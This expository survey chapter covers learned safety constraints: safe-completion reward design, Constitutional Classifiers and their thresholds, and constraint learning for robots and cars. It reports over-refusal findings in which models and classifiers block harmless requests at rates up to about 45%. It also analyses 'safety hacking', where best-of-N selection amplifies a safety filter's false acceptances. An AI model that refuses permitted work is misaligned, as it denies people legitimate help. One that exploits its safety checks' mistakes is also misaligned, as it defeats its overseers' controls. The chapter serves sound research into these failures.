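OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how fragile this was. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics, but refused to give the same information when the prompt was worded differently. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response rather than the request. The policy for illicit behaviour now forbids responses that would materially lower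 the barrier to harm, but allows general overviews.

In the first stage, a reasoning model reads the written policy and answers each prompt in one of three ways: in full, with a restricted overview, or with a refusal that offers alternatives. A second model removes the unsafe answers, and the policy learns to imitate the rest without seeing the written policy. The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models. The safety score $s$ is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for minor ones. The helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, can be high either because the response does what the user asked or because it offers a useful alternative. The reward is their product:

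$$r = h \cdot s.$$

To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit topics. They rated 90% of the answers from the safe-completion model as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 and o3 differed by similar amounts, but those models also differ in many other ways.

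Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, a model-based grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The similar pair did show a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

The experiment replaced the whole safety procedure, including the first-stage examples, so it doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in the same direction, with a growing number of training methods encouraging explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

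### Sum, product or gate

A third way to combine the scores is a gate, which gives a response its full helpfulness score if it passes the safety check and zero if it fails. The table applies all three methods to the paracetamol answers, using invented scores. Answer E, which is new, gives the right dose but leaves out the warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol, so it is slightly easier to read than A.

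| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Sum, $h + 0.5s$ | Product, $h \cdot s$ | Gate, $s \ge 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, detailed and correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| B, short and correct | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| C, overdose | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| D, refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| E, no warning | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The sum works like a fixed penalty, and at this weight the answer with the overdose scores higher than the refusal. The product ranks the overdose answer last, but it also keeps rewarding extra caution after an answer is safe enough. For example, a version of A with more warnings, scoring 1.0 for safety and 0.82 for helpfulness, would get a slightly higher reward than A.

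The gate treats safety as a limit, as a constraint should. But E now scores highest, because the gate gives no extra reward for passing by a wide margin. The gate also gives every failing answer the same reward, so if all the sampled answers to a prompt fail, GRPO can't favor the ones that came closest to passing.

Neither the product nor the gate corrects a judge's mistakes. If the safety model gives C a score of 0.2, or the gate lets C through 20% of the time, the overdose gets an average reward of 0.2, twice as much as the refusal.

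Ren and colleagues average the scores for the separate requirements in a prompt, because models meet all of them too rarely to learn from a reward given only for complete success. A response that meets four of five requirements gets 0.8, which is sensible if the unmet requirement concerns tone but not if it rules out a dangerous dose. When a requirement can be checked by a program, such as the use of a particular file format, they use the program instead of the learned classifier. Relying on the classifier alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 4.2 points.

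### Classifiers that block a response

A judge can also check responses while people use the system. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do this for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are language models fine-tuned on synthetic labels. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the written policy, again called a constitution, becomes training data.

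1. A model trained only to be helpful writes requests that cover the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to each request. As it was told which kind to write, the label comes with the text.
3. Developers alter the examples in many ways to make them more varied.
4. The classifier learns to predict, after each token, whether the whole response will be harmful, so it can stop a response partway through.

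The harmless examples in a safety classifier's training data need as much care as the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier that screens requests, was trained on about 1.26 million synthetic records. Of these, 35% were harmful, 48% were harmless requests close to a boundary in its constitution, and 17% were ordinary harmless requests.

A label on a whole conversation doesn't show where the harm begins. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, point out that a harmful and a harmless response can start with the same words, and that ordinary training would push the classifier towards a 50% estimate for that shared opening. They trained part of their new system with a loss that weights each position $t$ by

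$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $z_t$ is the classifier's harm score, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$ and two positions that score −3 and 2, the second receives 99.3% of the weight. The classifier can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no cost.

Developers must choose the score at which a safety classifier blocks a response. Cunningham and colleagues tested most of their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set each threshold so that the classifier blocked 0.1% of the conversations. This fixes roughly how often the classifier interferes with ordinary use. The number of harmful responses it misses then depends on how well it separates harmful responses from harmless ones.

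The table compares four systems. The first is a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which examines requests and responses separately. The second reads each response together with its request. The third uses a classifier that needs little compute to select exchanges for a better one to check. The fourth replaces that first classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations and needs almost no extra compute. The last column gives the number of methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

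| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Request and response together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system, but their rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, so much of the difference may come from changes in the traffic or the training data. The evidence on serious failures is also thin, because testers found only one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about 0.028 per 1,000, which is above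 the rate for the oldest design.

A refusal rate of 0.05% of all traffic is also a poor measure of how the classifier affects the people most likely to trigger it. If 1% of requests are legitimate questions about biology and chemistry, and all the refusals fall on them, the classifier refuses 5% of those questions. The probe did flag harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers.

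*BioFirewall* (2026) found that models can refuse at high rates when asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%, respectively. These refusals can come from the model's own training or from a separate classifier, so the figures don't measure the error rate of Constitutional Classifiers.

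Anthropic's classifiers check a finished model and are not used in its reward. The policy therefore isn't trained to satisfy them, although users can still look for their weaknesses.

### What a written rule settles

People can read a written rule, argue about it and change it. Mu and colleagues note that improving the grader's instructions affects all the data at once, whereas changing the instructions for human labellers may mean discarding labels and collecting new ones. But developers still have to retrain the policy for a rule change to affect it, and a classifier trained on synthetic examples needs new examples.

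Specific rules are also easier to judge than general ones. When Glaese and colleagues had pairs of raters judge the same conversations, the raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had said anything harmful, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that read each rule also detected violations better than a general safety classifier trained on the same 70% of 538 conversations. It ranked a conversation with a violation above one without 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the classifier. The two models had different output layers, which may explain part of the gap.

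A list of specific rules leaves gaps. When raters looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. Rules about single conversations also miss patterns across many of them. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but its tendency to favour stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions about social groups rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after training. On this scale, 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means always favouring the stereotyped answer.

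Even with a rule, the judge has to decide which cases it covers. Sparrow's rule on medicine forbids medical advice but allows general questions about medicine. Answer A, which gives the correct dose of paracetamol to someone with a headache, could count as either. If the labellers call it advice, the rule excludes A along with the overdose in C. A rule against exceeding the daily limit would exclude C and allow A, and stating the limit in the rule would help a judge that hasn't learned it. The judge would still have to add up the tablets in an answer that spreads them over a day.

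## Learning constraints for robots, vehicles and other control tasks

A labeller can judge a chatbot's answer as a whole, but a car or a robot makes hundreds of small decisions in one run, and most of them are harmless even if the run ends badly. To learn a constraint for such a system, developers must work out which moments were dangerous, often from evidence about the whole run.

A limit such as "no aggressive lane changes" is hard to write as a cost function. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that a cost function for unsafe driving has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and that passengers differ in what they consider safe. The right distance between cars also varies: when merging onto a highway, cars can be closer together in slow, dense traffic than at speed in bad weather (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024,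 *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). The driving simulator that Chirra and colleagues used has a simpler rule, which counts another car as too close when it enters an ellipse about 2.2 times as long as it is wide. The ellipse stays the same size at every speed.

A person could label each moment as safe or unsafe without writing a formula, but this takes a lot of work. In one of Chirra and colleagues' robot tasks, the method collected a label for every step of 7,892 runs, each 1,000 steps long. At one second per label, a person would need about 2,200 hours. Researchers have therefore tried to learn limits from evidence that takes less effort to collect.

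### Inferring a limit from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a limit from expert demonstrations. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid by the shortest path.

1. The agent first plans a direct path to the goal, with no constraint.
2. The expert took a detour. The algorithm marks a region that the agent crossed but the expert never visited as forbidden.
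3. The agent plans the shortest path that avoids this region.
4. The algorithm repeats the comparison until the agent's path matches the expert's.

Inferring constraints from demonstrations usually requires knowing the expert's reward. If a driver never overtakes, overtaking may be forbidden, or the driver may be in no hurry. Most methods assume that the reward is known, so that only a constraint can explain why the expert gives up reward. They also need experts who do the task well and obey the constraint. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) note that real collections of demonstrations often include unsafe and inefficient runs.

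Even a perfect expert can mislead the algorithm. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* that a constrained problem can have several best policies. If two routes are equally short and safe, and the expert always takes the left one, the algorithm may forbid the right one. If the limit applies only to average cost, the algorithm may instead allow a costly region, because an expert may occasionally enter it without breaking the limit.

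### Learning from a supervisor's interventions

A supervisor who stops a robot before it does something dangerous also provides evidence about the limit. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the probability of a stop depends on the cost the supervisor expects from that point on:

$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - \exp\Bigl(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

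Here $c_t$ is the cost $t$ steps ahead, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how cautious and how far-sighted the supervisor is. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, if a collision with a cost of 5 is certain, the chance of a stop is 42% ten steps before it and 96% two steps before it. The learner fits the costs that best explain when stops did and did not happen. It treats the absence of a stop as evidence of safety, so an inattentive supervisor would make dangerous places look safe.

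Poletti and colleagues tested this in a simulation with one goal and five hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback, the agent earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the simulated supervisor stopped the agent according to the same formula that the learner assumed. They also asked 100 volunteers when they would stop the agent in nine videos, and plotted the results for four of them. In three of those four, the formula came close to the typical human stopping time for at least one value of $\gamma$. This is a lenient test, because a different value could fit each video.

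### One flag for ten steps

Labelling a whole run safe or unsafe takes less attention than supervising every moment, but it creates a credit-assignment problem because the label doesn't show which steps were unsafe. Suppose a car cuts in front of another at step 7 of a ten-step run, brakes hard at steps 8 and 9, and otherwise keeps to its lane. The labeller flags the run as unsafe. The table uses invented numbers to show how two methods might divide the blame among the steps.

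| | Steps 1–6 | Step 7, cut-in | Steps 8–9, braking | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost per step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RLSF, training label | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| RLSF, learned cost per step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TraCeS, safety factor per step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 |

RLSF, the method of Chirra and colleagues, copies the run's flag to every step. It would be more direct to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply the estimates, but over 1,000 steps at 99% each, the product is only 0.00004, which makes training unstable. Copying the flag avoids this problem but produces nine wrong labels in the example. Chirra and colleagues expect the correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones once there are enough runs. RLSF gives a kind of step a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe runs than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

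Suppose the data contains 20 runs like this one and 80 safe runs. Lane-keeping occurs 780 times in the safe runs and 140 times in the unsafe ones, so its cost is 0. The cut-in occurs only in unsafe runs, so its cost is 1. Hard braking is mostly a sensible reaction to a cut-in, but it occurs 20 times in safe runs and 40 times in unsafe ones, so its cost is also 1. The learned cost of the run is therefore 3, but the true cost is 1.

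Chirra and colleagues prove that this error can only raise the estimated cost. A policy within the limit on the learned cost is therefore also within the true limit, if the flags are correct and the data covers every situation. The policy may still be needlessly cautious, and in this example it would learn to avoid braking.

RLSF collects flags only on runs that contain enough situations unlike those already labelled, so it needs fewer flags as training goes on. With one flag for each 1,000-step run, it learned a speed limit for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, from about 4,200 flags. The walker exceeded the limit on 0.05% of steps and earned 94% as much reward as the best policy trained on the true cost. In seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF earned about 80% or more of the reward of the corresponding policy trained on the true cost.

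The driving results needed far more labels. An untrained driving policy was so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have been flagged, so Chirra and colleagues labelled each step separately. For lane changes, this meant about 3,500 runs of 100 steps, or 350,000 labels. The policy trained with RLSF was about as safe as one trained on the true cost, and much safer than one trained on reward alone, even though that reward included a penalty of 100 for each collision. These results show that RLSF can learn driving limits from step labels, but they don't show that it can find the dangerous moment from a single label for a whole drive.

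### Spreading blame with TraCeS

TraCeS, Low and Kumar's method, estimates the factor by which each step reduces the probability that the whole run is safe. A neural network computes each factor from the current step and a summary of the earlier ones. In the table, the factors multiply to $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.09$, so the model gives the run a 9% chance of being safe and attributes most of the reduction to the cut-in. No factor can exceed 1, so careful driving later can't make up for an earlier violation.

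The policy then has to keep the sum of the factors' logarithms, averaged over runs, above $\log 0.9$. This is stricter than requiring an average safety probability of 90%. If every run is either like the one in the table or certain to be safe, the requirement on average probability would allow 11% of runs to be like the one in the table, while the logarithmic limit allows 4.4%.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which a run was unsafe if it contained more than 25 violations. TraCeS had to learn this limit from the flags, whereas RLSF was given it. TraCeS averaged fewer than 25 violations per run on all 12 tasks. The table shows four of them.

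| Task | Method | Reward | True cost | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a circle | RLSF | 14.3 | 33.8 | 7,479 |
| | TraCeS | 17.4 | 11.3 | 4,005 |
| Point robot in a circle | RLSF | 41.9 | 1.6 | 3,244 |
| | TraCeS | 43.2 | 16.2 | 5,830 |
| Ant | RLSF | 2,221 | 5.8 | 9,036 |
| | TraCeS | 2,885 | 19.5 | 4,657 |
| Walker2d | RLSF | 2,798 | 0.3 | 15,227 |
| | TraCeS | 2,211 | 24.1 | 5,735 |

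TraCeS often needed fewer labels, but on Walker2d it earned less reward and had a much higher safety cost. Both methods also started from models pre-trained on recorded runs that a script had labelled.

The learned factors correctly assigned little blame to stretches without violations. They assigned most of it to steps just after the running total reached 25, although every violation had the same true cost. The flag changes at that point, so TraCeS partly learned which step made the run fail instead of how dangerous each step was.

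### A correct ranking with the wrong average

Labellers can also compare two runs and say which is safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that a Bradley-Terry cost model fitted to such comparisons can underestimate danger because true costs are often heavy-tailed. After a robot hits one obstacle, it is more likely to hit others, so a few runs have very high costs. Whether the average cost stays within a limit depends on how high those costs are, which a ranking doesn't record.

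In this hypothetical example, costs are measured from the limit, so a positive number is a violation.

| Run | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5, repeated collisions | +20 | +3 |
| Average | +2 | −1.4 |

The learned costs rank every run correctly and have the right signs, so the model would score 100% on both kinds of label. But the learned average meets the limit even though the true average breaks it. Multiplying every learned cost by the same positive number wouldn't help, because the average would stay negative.

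The example supports the claim that a perfect ranking can hide a violation, but it doesn't show that Bradley-Terry fitting must underestimate the average. Li and colleagues say that the model tends to infer symmetric costs, though its formula doesn't require this. A more likely cause of underestimation is that raising a cost already on the right side barely reduces the training loss. At +3, run 5 contributes a loss of only 0.05 from its flag and 0.02 from its comparison with run 4.

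Their method, PbCRL, changes the flag loss for unsafe runs. Write $\hat C$ for a run's learned total cost. Where Safe RLHF's cost model uses $-\log s(\hat C)$, PbCRL uses

$$L_{\text{unsafe}} = -\log s(\hat C - \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the width of a "dead zone" above the limit. With $\delta = 1$, this loss pushes run 5 upwards 2.5 times as hard when its cost is +3. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the new loss always gives an unsafe run a higher cost than the old one. But the proof doesn't show that the cost is high enough. In the example, run 5 has to exceed +10 before the learned average breaks the limit.

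PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ while the policy trains, by comparing the share of runs the model classifies as unsafe with the share labellers flag. This corrects runs on the wrong side of the limit, but it wouldn't detect the mistake in the example, where both shares are 20%.

A further term in the loss rewards variance in the learned costs. As Razin and colleagues found for reward models, training is slow when the scores are nearly equal. PbCRL adds

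$$L_{\text{SNR}} = -\zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat C)}{H},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the comparison labels and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the term. In Goal, a task in which a robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, this term lowered the true cost halfway through training from 24.8 to 18.4. It also raised the final reward from 20.7 to 23.4, at almost the same final cost. A weight ten times as large made training unstable and cut the final reward to 6.5.

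### How well PbCRL works

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF and with Safe RLHF's cost model, adapted to control tasks. Each method received 20,000 labelling queries. The table gives the average true cost, with the reward in brackets. The first three tasks have a speed limit and the others have obstacles.

| Task | Limit | PbCRL | RLSF | Adapted Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.7 (2,367) | 3.3 (2,084) | 5.6 (2,494) |
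| Walker2d | 5 | 4.6 (2,659) | 3.7 (2,415) | 4.9 (2,807) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 4.9 (5,247) | 4.1 (4,816) | 5.9 (5,948) |
| Goal | 20 | 18.5 (23.4) | 8.2 (5.8) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Push | 35 | 34.9 (3.2) | 20.1 (1.1) | 41.9 (4.1) |
| Button | 40 | 37.5 (8.7) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 50.8 (9.0) |

The adapted Safe RLHF broke the true limit on five of the six tasks, although on the navigation tasks its learned cost was close to the limit it was given. The clearest evidence that an accurate cost model isn't enough to keep a policy within the limit comes from Button, where the adapted Safe RLHF had a slightly more accurate cost model than PbCRL (82% against 80%) but its policy exceeded the limit by 27%. On Walker2d it stayed within the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL, so underestimating the cost doesn't always matter.

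Developers could also give the ordinary model a stricter limit, much as Dai and colleagues added a margin. Li and colleagues found that this lowered the true cost on Goal but gave a worse balance of reward and safety than PbCRL. The dead zone in PbCRL needs tuning, because a width of 2 made the policy too cautious.

The comparison with RLSF is less fair. Li and colleagues attribute its poor results to learning from flags that cover long stretches, but RLSF's developers had avoided such flags on Goal and Push. With a flag for every step, RLSF earned a reward of 24.7 on a version of Goal with a limit of 40, compared with 5.8 here. RLSF had far more labels and a looser limit in that test, so the two results don't show which method is better.

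In simulated driving, PbCRL kept the average cost at 0.07 on a blocked road and 0.08 when changing lanes, against a limit of 0.1. The adapted Safe RLHF exceeded the limit in both cases, while RLSF earned less reward than PbCRL. Li and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on Safe RLHF's human labels. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% on harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and a similar win rate on helpfulness. But both policies had average learned costs of about −3, so this experiment doesn't test whether PbCRL prevents violations near the limit.

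### Learning the policy directly

Errors in separate reward and cost models can add up over a long task. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore train a policy without fitting either model. Their method, PreSa, learns from recorded clips that are compared on how well they do the task. Each clip is also labeled safe or unsafe, but clips don't need to be compared on safety.

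PreSa extends the idea behind DPO to a series of actions. A clip's score is

$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which is positive if training has made the clip's actions more probable overall. The comparisons push the score of the better clip above that of the worse one. For safety, PreSa subtracts the average score of all clips and turns the result into a probability that the clip is safe. If training makes each of ten actions in an unsafe clip 10% less probable, the score is about −1.05 with $\beta = \gamma = 1$. With an average score of zero, the clip then has a 74% probability of being unsafe.

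A Lagrange multiplier holds the average probability of a correct classification above a chosen level while the policy learns from the comparisons. This constraint differs from a limit on the policy's own cost. Very confident classifications of easy clips can offset a mistake on a dangerous one, and the constraint doesn't cover situations missing from the recordings. PreSa still has a credit-assignment problem, because an unsafe flag lowers the score of every action in the clip.

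Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in an extended abstract with the same title, report that PreSa was at least as safe as offline methods that were given the true costs. They used simulated labels in most tasks, but also tested PreSa on driving data that people had labelled. On that data, PreSa completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than an adapted version of Safe RLHF.

### Scripts in place of human labellers

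The driving test is unusual in using human labels. In the RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL experiments, a script produced the safety labels for every control task, using the cost function hidden from the learner. This makes the experiments easy to repeat, but a script applies its rule more exactly than a person could. In the TraCeS experiments, a run with 25 violations was labelled safe and one with 26 unsafe, a difference that someone watching a robot for 1,000 steps would be unlikely to notice.

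The hidden rules were also simple, such as a maximum speed or a cost of 1 for each collision. The experiments therefore test whether a method can recover an existing formula. A rule such as "no aggressive lane changes" is harder to learn because nobody has a formula for it and labellers may disagree about which lane changes are aggressive.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that PbCRL assumes consistent, noise-free labels. Labeling errors would probably worsen the underestimate that PbCRL is meant to correct, because random errors shrink the largest gaps most.

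## How learned constraints fail, and how to check them

A learned constraint inherits its labellers' mistakes, and these mistakes move the boundary between what it admits and what it blocks. Take a group of similar answers, of which a share $p$ are really harmful. Suppose labellers miss a share $a$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flag a share $b$ of the safe ones. They then flag $p(1-a) + (1-p)b$ of the group, and a well-fitted classifier gives this rate as the chance of harm. Its 50% line therefore lies where

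$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b = 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.5-b}{1-a-b}.$$

If labellers miss 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, $p = 0.48/0.78$, or about 62%. A developer who thinks the classifier blocks every answer that is more likely harmful than not will let through answers with up to a 62% chance of harm. The same formula works for other cut-offs.

| Classifier's cut-off | True chance of harm there, 20% missed | True chance of harm there, 40% missed |
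|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 83% |
| 20% | 23% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 4% | 5% |

Stricter cut-offs shift less, because the wrongly flagged safe answers roughly make up for the missed harmful ones.

A developer who knows both error rates can adjust the cut-off, but a single miss rate is usually an average over different kinds of violation. If labellers miss 5% of obvious violations and 70% of overdoses, and overdoses make up 23% of the harmful answers, the average miss rate is 20%. Correcting for that average lowers the cut-off from 50% to 41%. Answer C, which recommends too much paracetamol, still passes because only three in ten labellers notice the dose, giving it a score of 30%.

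### When selection favours the filter's mistakes

Best-of-N selection can discard every answer that fails a safety filter before choosing among the rest. This stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, but it works only if the filter admits nothing harmful. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the filter wrongly accepts a few harmful answers. It defines safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the learned constraint but violates the real one.

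They divide the failure into two stages. The first is contamination, in which the filter lets unsafe answers through. The second is amplification, in which the share of unsafe answers rises further when the system picks the admitted answer with the highest learned reward. Ordinary over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward model, but amplification can occur even when the reward model is right, because a harmful answer may really be more helpful to the person who asked for it.

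Let $S(t)$ be the probability that one sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above $t$. Let $U(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe answer that passes. If none of the $N$ samples is a safe admitted answer above $t$, and at least one is an unsafe admitted answer above $t$, the system returns an unsafe answer. For every $t$, therefore,

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \ge \bigl(1-S(t)\bigr)^N - \bigl(1-S(t)-U(t)\bigr)^N.$$

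Suppose no safe answer scores above some $t$, but 1% of samples are false acceptances that score above $t$. The chance of returning a false acceptance is then at least 63% at $N = 100$ and 99% at $N = 500$.

The general tail condition requires a threshold $t_N$, which may rise with $N$, such that

$$N\,S(t_N) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,U(t_N) \to \infty.$$

The expected number of safe answers above the threshold approaches zero, while the expected number of false acceptances above it grows without limit. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking then approaches 1.

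Optimization can find a learned constraint's errors even when its average accuracy is high, as it can with a reward model alone. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is an unsafe answer that the constraint wrongly accepts and the reward model slightly prefers to the safe answers. Choosing the highest-reward accepted answer from about 3,000 samples will then return an unsafe answer 95% of the time.

A simulation by the same team shows the two stages separately. In the simulation, 39% of answers are safe and admitted, 1% are unsafe but admitted, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%, so 1 in 40 admitted answers is unsafe. Safe answers have a higher true reward (0.8 against 0.2), but the learned reward adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe answers that the filter admits. The system returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time at $N = 1$ and 99.96% at $N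 = 8{,}192$.

Choosing at random among the admitted answers kept the rate near its starting level, so drawing more samples did not cause the failure by itself. When the team gave both groups the same noise, the rate fell to zero by $N = 32$.

### A test with real filters and reward models

For a more realistic test, the team used 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked those that passed with a reward model, first Beaver, which Dai's team had released with Safe RLHF, and then Skywork-Reward-V2. They used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to determine which responses were really unsafe.

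| Reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | Only unsafe answers admitted, N = 256 | Unsafe answer outscored a safe one, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns add up to the total, apart from rounding. Drawing more samples made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. Both reward models ranked the same responses after the same filter, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking.

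The Skywork result shows that combining a filter with a large search doesn't always lead to safety hacking. It depends on whether safe or unsafe answers dominate the highest scores. Although the rate fell up to $N = 256$, it could still rise at larger $N$, where rarer answers start to matter.

Beaver learned only from labels about helpfulness, which may explain why it favoured harmful answers, though the experiment didn't isolate this cause. If it is the cause, separating helpfulness from harm, as Safe RLHF does, makes the filter's mistakes more serious.

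The increase with Beaver was also smaller than in the simulation. With another filter, ShieldGemma, the rate rose only from 12.1% to 14.8%. All these rates are for deliberately harmful requests, and they depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes.

### What regularised selection can and cannot do

A developer can limit amplification by favouring high scores less strongly. Wachi and colleagues test a method called constrained pessimistic sampling. It caps the learned rewards, then picks an admitted answer at random, with probabilities that rise with the capped reward. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far these probabilities move from an equal chance for every admitted sample. It is another form of the Rényi divergence described earlier, with $D_2 = \log(1+\chi^2)$. If a share $\kappa$ of admitted answers are unsafe, any method with this divergence returns an unsafe one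 with probability at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa = 2.5\%$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the limit is 18%, however many samples the system draws. In the simulation, the actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% with strong regularisation, but reached 15% at the largest $N$ when regularisation was very weak.

The bound protects against a reward model that favours false acceptances, but it doesn't remove any false acceptances. With the Skywork reward model, regularised selection returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score, because regularisation weakened a ranking that was helping. A developer who doesn't know whether the ranking helps or favours false acceptances may still accept this loss in return for a limit on the worst outcome.

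### Refusing harmless requests

A constraint can also fail by blocking answers it should allow. Developers test for this with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports results from several such benchmarks, run in August 2026 on six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older benchmark, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject. Low refusal rates on XSTest therefore don't show that developers have solved the problem.

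On the hard version of OR-Bench, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so most of the needless refusals came from the classifier added as a constraint. The benchmark contains prompts chosen to cause refusals, so these are not the rates for ordinary traffic.

Two language models judged whether each reply was a refusal. Jordan checked 100 replies by hand, most of them difficult cases. When the two judges gave the same verdict, Jordan agreed with it 91% of the time. In seven of the eight cases where Jordan disagreed, the judges had called the reply a refusal and Jordan called it compliance, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

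A high refusal rate doesn't mean a model is safe. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, mostly older, and found almost no correlation on OR-Bench between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered toxic ones unsafely ($r = -0.03$).

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
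| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The comparison shows that some models separate harmful from harmless requests much better than others. A developer still can't avoid the trade-off by moving a cut-off, because for any one classifier, a stricter cut-off blocks more harmless answers as well as more harmful ones. The refusal figures are more reliable than the harm figures, because the study's two judge models agreed less about harm.

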